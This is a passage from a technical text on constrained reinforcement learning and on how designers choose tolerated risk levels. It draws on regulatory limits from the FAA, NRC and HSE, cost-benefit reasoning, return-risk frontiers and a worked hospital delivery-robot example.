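The stated confidence applies to one use of the procedure. If a designer draws new samples and tries again whenever the procedure rejects a controller, the chance of at least one false certificate grows with each attempt. With $\delta = 0.1\%$ and 100 attempts, it can approach 10%. Because $\delta$ limits how often the procedure both accepts a controller and is wrong, up to a tenth of the certificates could be false if the procedure accepts only 1% of the time.

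Littlewood and Strigini apply a related distinction to formal proofs and good engineering practice, which they treat as evidence that a program has no faults at all, or evidence for its "probability of perfection". Being 99% confident that a proof of zero risk is sound does not imply a failure rate of 1%, because if the proof is wrong, the failure rate could be one in a billion or one in two.

### Uncertainty sets from data

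Designers who plan for the worst model also need data to decide how large the uncertainty set should be. For a set based on total variation, the calculation again uses the union bound. For any single event, the observed frequency over $N$ samples is too low by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. With $|S|$ possible next states there are $2^{|S|}$ events, and the estimate has to be accurate for all of them at every state-action pair. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true distributions all lie within

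$$t \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{|S|\ln 2 + \ln(|S||A|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the observed ones. For 10 states, 5 actions, 100 samples and $\delta = 10\%$, this is 0.26, the figure given earlier for the sets used by Russel and colleagues.

In the example with 100 states, 16 million samples per state-action pair are enough to detect every transition with probability above one in a million, but $t$ is still 0.16%. The set therefore includes a model in which every action in every state leads to a fall with probability 0.16%. Reducing this probability to one in a million would take about 40 trillion samples per pair.

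An almost-sure constraint can never hold under every model in a set of this kind, because $t$ is positive for any finite $N$. The designer has to exclude some transitions on grounds other than the data, such as the fact that a robot in the ward cannot reach the stairwell in one step.

Limiting each transition's probability separately can give a much smaller set. By the argument behind Castellano and colleagues' bound, any transition missing from the 16 million samples has a probability below one in a million, with 99% confidence. For a fall that never appears in the data, this limit is about 1,600 times lower than the total-variation limit.

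### Learning without violations

An agent without a model cannot avoid violations while it learns, so an agent that must never violate a constraint needs some knowledge before its first action.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 for limits on expected cost. If the agent knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, their algorithm keeps every policy it uses during learning within the limit, with high probability. It starts with the known policy and switches to others once a pessimistic estimate of their cost is low enough. The reward lost during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, a second algorithm keeps the total excess cost bounded however long learning continues.

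If a known policy causes fewer violations than the limit allows, the agent can use the margin to explore. Suppose the limit is 0.05 violations per run, the known policy averages 0.02, and a run can contain at most one violation. The agent can then try a completely unknown policy on 3% of its runs, because even if that policy always causes a violation, the average is $0.97 \times 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.0494$. With a limit of zero there is no margin, so the agent cannot explore this way.

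Other methods restrict where the agent may go. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an exploring agent should use only policies that leave it able to return to its starting point with a chosen probability, according to its current beliefs about the environment. They proved that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of safe policies. In a simulation of Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods, which can leave a rover stuck.

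In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause gave a method for an agent that starts in a known safe region and knows where each action leads, but not which other places are safe. The method assumes that nearby places have similar safety levels. The agent measures the places it visits and enters a new one only if it is safe with high confidence and offers a safe way back. Suppose a rover measures a slope of 10° and can handle up to 25°. If the slope changes by at most 2° per metre, all the ground within 7.5 metres is safe to enter. The rover can take new measurements there to extend the safe region. If the ground drops suddenly within those 7.5 metres, the assumption is false, and the rover may fall before it detects the error.

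## How a designer can choose the tolerated level of risk

Deploying a system means tolerating some risk unless the designer can rule out the hazard from knowledge of how the system works. A figure such as one in a million is incomplete until the designer says whether it is the risk per step, per hour, per mission, per person per year, or over the life of a whole fleet.

### Units of exposure

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes a million trips a day, and each trip has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious collision. The fleet then has one collision a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is

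$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

The owner of a single robot that makes 20 trips a day would wait about 137 years on average for a collision.

The 63% depends on the robots crashing independently of one another, but the expected number of collisions does not. If the only hazard is a software fault that makes every robot crash on one day in a million, the average is still one collision a day, but the collisions would happen a million at a time, about 2,700 years apart on average.

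A person's risk depends on how often they meet a robot. If each encounter has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the person, a visitor who meets one robot a year faces an annual risk of one in a million, while a nurse who meets 5,000 a year faces an annual risk of about 1 in 200.

### Borrowing a regulator's limit

Regulators have set limits for many hazardous activities, often after years of public argument. A designer who adopts one of these limits can point to a risk that society already tolerates.

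For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires worse outcomes to be less probable. Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives these orders of magnitude.

| Severity of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
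| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They concluded that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total for every design was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total.

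One in a billion per flight hour is therefore the limit for each failure condition. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a single condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in the fleet's lifetime, and 100 such conditions would cause six catastrophes on average. A designer who applied the figure to a robot's total risk would be 100 times stricter than the Concorde regulators, while one who applied it separately to 10,000 failure conditions would be 100 times laxer.

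The FAA adds that the figures are not targets for the accident rate. Meeting them is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to other risks. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed "one-tenth of one percent" of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of one in 2 million. A relative limit is easy to explain, but it doubles if the other risks double, even though reactors are no safer. The goals come from a policy statement, not a regulation.

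*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, sets limits on an individual's yearly risk of death. It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. In the robot example, the visitor's risk is at the broadly acceptable boundary, and the nurse's risk is five times the limit for workers.

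Between the two boundaries, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE also proposes a separate limit for large accidents, under which the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site should not exceed one in 5,000 a year. A fleet with a shared software fault could meet every limit on individual risk and still exceed a limit of this kind.

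A limit from one industry may make little sense in another. HSE's upper limits come from the activities that are hardest to control, and the risks in most industries are well below them. In construction, about one worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000, so a robot that only just met the limit for workers would be about 20 times as dangerous as the average building job. The 50-death figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and HSE warns that it may not suit burst dams or crowd disasters. According to a guide to nuclear risk published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the nuclear limits also do not apply unchanged to other industries.

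The limits are nonetheless widely used. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice. HSE describes its own figures as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

### Weighing costs against benefits

A limit sets the most risk that is tolerable, but ALARP also requires further reductions where they are worth making. The test comes from a 1949 British court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The judgment, as HSE quotes it, weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. An owner may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

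In most cases, inspectors compare the precautions with established good practice, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. A new kind of robot may have no established practice, and a cost–benefit analysis can then help.

Such an analysis needs a price for risk, usually the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. This figure is the sum of what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and it doesn't imply that anyone would accept £2 million in exchange for certain death.

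Suppose every tenfold reduction in a robot's yearly probability $\delta$ of killing someone costs £2,300 a year. Precautions that reduce the probability to $\delta$ then cost about $1{,}000\ln(1/\delta)$ pounds a year. With a life valued at £2 million, the total yearly cost is

$$1{,}000\,\ln(1/\delta) + 2{,}000{,}000\,\delta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = 1{,}000/2{,}000{,}000$, or 1 in 2,000. If the whole risk falls on one long-term patient, this is five times HSE's limit for the public. HSE objects more generally that a pure comparison of costs and benefits puts no upper bound on risk.

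The requirement of gross disproportion makes the result stricter. HSE has no formula for it but reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. For workers, the operator can refuse a precaution only if it costs more than three times its benefits. For the public, the factor is 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, the operator in the example must keep paying for precautions until the risk is 1 in 20,000, half the limit.

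The tolerated risk is only as accurate as the prices used to calculate it. If the designer values a life at £4 million, the tolerated risk halves. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so an analysis that used each patient's own valuation would protect rich patients better than poor ones. A designer can avoid this by using one value for everyone. HSE expects operators to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, and it does not accept a cost–benefit analysis as the only argument for refusing a precaution.

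### The frontier of return against risk

A designer who is unsure how heavily to penalize risk can start by computing how much reward each level of risk allows. Let $J(d)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected constraint cost is at most $d$. The graph of $J$ is the frontier of return against risk.

In the stairwell example, the robot earned 7 with no violations when it took the corridor, and 10 with 0.1 violations per delivery when it took the stairs. Suppose it can also take the stairs slowly, which earns 9 with 0.02 violations per delivery.

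| Policy | Violations per delivery | Reward | Reward gained per extra violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 7 | |
| Stairs, slowly | 0.02 | 9 | 100 |
| Stairs, normal speed | 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 |

The robot can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by choosing between them at random. The frontier therefore consists of two line segments, whose slopes, 100 and 12.5, are the Lagrange multipliers.

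To see why, let $\lambda$ be the optimal multiplier at threshold $d$. Under strong duality, no policy $\pi$ has a penalised score $R(\pi) - \lambda(C(\pi)-d)$ above $J(d)$. The best policy for another threshold $d'$ earns $J(d')$ and costs at most $d'$, so

$$J(d') \;\le\; J(d) + \lambda\,(d'-d).$$

The frontier never rises above the line with slope $\lambda$ that touches it at $d$. The multiplier is therefore the reward the agent gains per unit of extra risk when the designer relaxes the limit slightly. The multiplier is 100 at a limit of 0.01 violations and 12.5 at a limit of 0.05. At exactly 0.02, any multiplier between 12.5 and 100 is optimal.

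A designer therefore often needs only a rough estimate of how much reward they would give up to prevent a violation. A designer who would give up 20 units and one who would give up 90 both choose to take the stairs slowly. A designer would choose differently only if they would give up less than 12.5 units or more than 100.

Comparing multipliers can also expose an inconsistent set of limits. Suppose one robot has a limit of 0.01 and an identical one on another ward has a limit of 0.05. Raising the first limit by 0.005 violations per delivery gains 0.5 units of reward, and lowering the second by the same amount loses about 0.06, while the total risk stays the same. Equalising the multipliers maximises the total reward for a given total risk, but it does not account for who bears that risk. Here, patients on the first ward would face a higher risk so that someone else's delivery could be faster.

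The designer still has to choose a point on the frontier. A sharp corner, such as the one at 0.02, is an obvious candidate. On a smooth curve, the point where the bend looks sharpest depends on the scale of the axes. Varying the multiplier can also miss points when the designer plans for the worst model, as in the machine example, where no multiplier yields the best service policy.

### One policy for many thresholds

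Each point on the frontier normally requires a separate training run. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead train a single policy that takes the threshold $\epsilon$ as an input, so the designer can change the threshold without retraining. Their example is a car that needs different limits on an empty motorway and in a crowded city.

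Their method, CCPO, first learns how the future reward and cost of each action depend on the threshold. It writes each of them as a product $\psi(s,a)^\top z(\epsilon)$, where $\psi$ describes the state and action and $z$ describes the threshold. Data from a few thresholds can then provide estimates for the others. Next, CCPO computes improved action probabilities for each threshold:

$$q(a \mid s,\epsilon) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s,\epsilon)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid \epsilon) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,a \mid \epsilon)}{\eta}\right).$$

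Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost. Solving a convex optimisation problem gives $\lambda$ and $\eta$ for each threshold, with a limit on how far the policy may change in one update. The policy network then learns to imitate $q$ at many thresholds at once.

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on simulated robots that had to run between two boundaries or circle inside a safe region. They collected data at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at 13 thresholds from 10 to 70. The table shows how far a run's cost exceeded the threshold on average, for CCPO and two alternatives. One alternative is a Lagrangian method with the threshold as an extra input, and the other mixes the actions of two policies trained at the nearest thresholds.

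| Task | CCPO | Threshold as an input | Mixture of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car, circling | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circling | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone, running | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant, running | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on four of the five tasks. On the ant, a simulated walking robot, the mixture was safer and earned only about 5% less reward. Even with policies trained at six thresholds instead of three, the mixture's average excess on the other four tasks was still 12.5, compared with 0.69 for CCPO.

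The excess is above zero in every row, so a designer who sets the threshold to 30 cannot assume that costs will stay below 30 and has to measure them at each setting. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess in expected cost. The bound shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows, but its proof assumes that $z(\epsilon)$ is close to a polynomial. The lowest threshold tested was 10, so the results do not show whether such a policy can be adjusted to allow almost no risk.

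Yao and colleagues mention similar work on learning from recorded data, including *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The designer of the Sauté agent that trained with random starting budgets can also choose a new budget for each run.

### The preferences of the people at risk

A frontier shows the designer how much could be gained by accepting more risk, but the people who bear the risk may not share the gain. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks people accept by comparing death rates and benefits across existing activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great when the risks are voluntary as when they are imposed. HSE also sets a higher limit for workers than for the public, but only by a factor of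 10.

Behaviour reveals a preference only if people know the risk and have an alternative. A tenant who lives with a faulty gas heater may not know about the fault, or may be unable to afford another flat. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues criticise Starr's approach on such grounds in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argue that people accept a risk only as part of an option, so the same risk can be acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another. Patients might accept 0.02 violations per delivery if the alternative is no medicine, but refuse that rate if using the corridor would take only a minute longer.

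This suggests that a designer can consult patients by asking whether they would rather have the slow robot or the fast one, after telling them how often each crosses the line and how long they would wait. Most patients can answer that question, but have no opinion about whether the limit should be 0.02 or 0.03.

The public can demand strict safety controls even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, British regulators consulted the public on licensing for adventure activities. The public wanted licensing, even though the historic risk of death was low and formal licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE attributes this to the high standard of care that people expect from organisations that look after the young.

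An average can also be much lower than the risk some people face. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which was below the broadly acceptable level. But HSE was concerned about tenants, often young, whose landlords skipped cheap safety checks. If a tenth of the population had borne all the risk, their risk would have been about 1 in 150,000 a year.

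Consent is difficult to use mainly because people disagree. If everyone near a robot has a veto, a single objector can stop a service that hundreds of others want. If the majority decides, it can impose a risk on the few people whom the robot passes most often. A limit on each person's risk restricts what the majority can impose.

### A procedure with invented numbers

A designer can combine these approaches. The designer first states the harmful events, the people at risk and the external limits, all in the same units, and then proceeds as follows.

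1. Test whether zero risk is feasible. If a zero-risk policy does the task well enough, use it.
2. Otherwise, compute the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, ignoring the reward.
3. Compare this risk with the limits. If it is too high, change the system, the task or the horizon and return to step 1, or do not deploy.
4. If it is within the limits, use the frontier to choose a policy between the lowest achievable risk and the limits.

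Steps 2 and 3 come before any training for reward because a Lagrangian method with an unreachable limit only drives its multiplier up.

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital's 50 robots each make 40 deliveries a day, or 730,000 a year in total. The event to avoid is a serious injury. The hospital requires that no individual face a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year and that the whole fleet cause at most 0.1 injuries a year. The most exposed person is a nurse who is nearby for 2,000 deliveries a year. To be cautious, the designer assumes that she would be the victim of any accident during those deliveries.

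Any moving robot can slip, so only parked robots have zero risk. Among policies that make deliveries, crawling has the lowest risk, causing 20 injuries per 100 million deliveries.

| Design | Injuries per 100 million deliveries | Nurse's yearly risk | Fleet injuries per year | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 20 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.15 | No |
| Crawling, with routes away from the nurse | 20 | 1 in 16,700 | 0.15 | No |
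| Crawling, with soft bumpers | 4 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Walking pace, with soft bumpers | 4.8 | 1 in 10,400 | 0.035 | Yes |

The second design changes the task so that the nurse is exposed to only 300 deliveries a year. This satisfies the individual limit, but it moves the risk to other people, and the fleet still exceeds its own limit. The third design changes the system by adding bumpers that prevent 80% of injuries. If the hospital could not fit bumpers, it could use the second design and cut the number of deliveries by a third, because the fleet limit covers a whole year.

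The last two designs are both acceptable, so the designer compares the money saved with the injuries caused. Walking pace saves one minute per delivery, worth about £24,000 a year if an hour of robot time is worth £2, but it causes about 0.006 extra injuries a year. That is a gain of about £4.2 million per extra injury, so a hospital that would spend at most £1 million to prevent an injury would choose walking pace.

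But walking pace leaves the nurse's risk only 4% below the limit, so the risk exceeds the limit if the true injury rate is 5% above the estimate. Crawling leaves a margin of 20%. Neither rate is easy to verify from deliveries alone, as the rule of three shows, so the designer has a reason to keep the larger margin.

Regulators sometimes ban an activity outright. HSE rules out activities in its unacceptable region unless the operator can modify them or there are exceptional reasons to keep them. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, because exposure to it was so hard to control.

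### Absolute rules beside a tolerated risk

A designer can make some constraints absolute and others probabilistic. The FAA, for example, requires each catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and does not allow any single failure to cause one, however improbable that single failure is. It allows narrow exceptions, such as for a single failure so physically implausible that no one expects it ever to happen.

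The absolute rule that no single failure may be catastrophic guards against errors in the estimated probabilities. Two control channels, like the separately written programs in the previous section, can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, for example because both rely on the same connector. To show that the design meets the rule, an engineer has to look for shared parts like that connector.

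An absolute rule is most practical for something the controller decides or an inspector can check. The robot can always obey a rule against starting a delivery after a failed brake test, but whether it slides over a line also depends on the floor. HSE similarly expects a dangerous machine to have its guard in place even during brief use, although the guard does not eliminate the risk of injury.

In an MDP, the designer can impose both kinds of constraint on the same policy:

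$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[\text{reward}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(A) = 0 \;\;\text{and}\;\; P_\pi(V) \le \delta,$$

where $A$ is the event that must never happen and $V$ the one with a tolerated risk. In a finite model, the deletion algorithm can remove every action that could lead to $A$. The designer then solves the chance-constrained problem with the actions that remain.

Removing actions can raise the lowest achievable risk of $V$. If a robot must never enter an operating theatre, it may have to take a longer route past more people. If the rule exists to prevent injuries, the designer should compute the total risk of injury with and without it. If the rule raises that risk, it needs a different justification.

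### Who should set the number

The company that builds a robot gains from faster deliveries and bears few of the injuries, so it has an interest in a lax limit. But it also knows the system best and can compute the frontier, which outsiders usually cannot. A public body could set the upper limits, and the company could choose a point below them and publish its reasons.

Governments disagree about how much risk to tolerate. In Britain, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government should define the national standard for tolerable risk instead of leaving it to individual regulators. The UK government has accepted the principle of all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations. An elected government can answer to voters for the standard it sets. But the taskforce also wanted to correct a culture it considered too conservative,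 so giving the decision to the government may also change how much risk is tolerated.

In the United States, companies propose their own risk measures and objectives under Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rule, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. They must also show how their design protects the public. This suits new reactor designs that older rules did not anticipate, but the regulator must then judge the choice of measure as well as the result.

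The NRC has also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which is closely related to ALARP, while leaving the dose limits unchanged (Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026)). Operators who meet the limits would then have less reason to reduce exposure further. The choice of limit would matter more, because it may determine how much risk people face.
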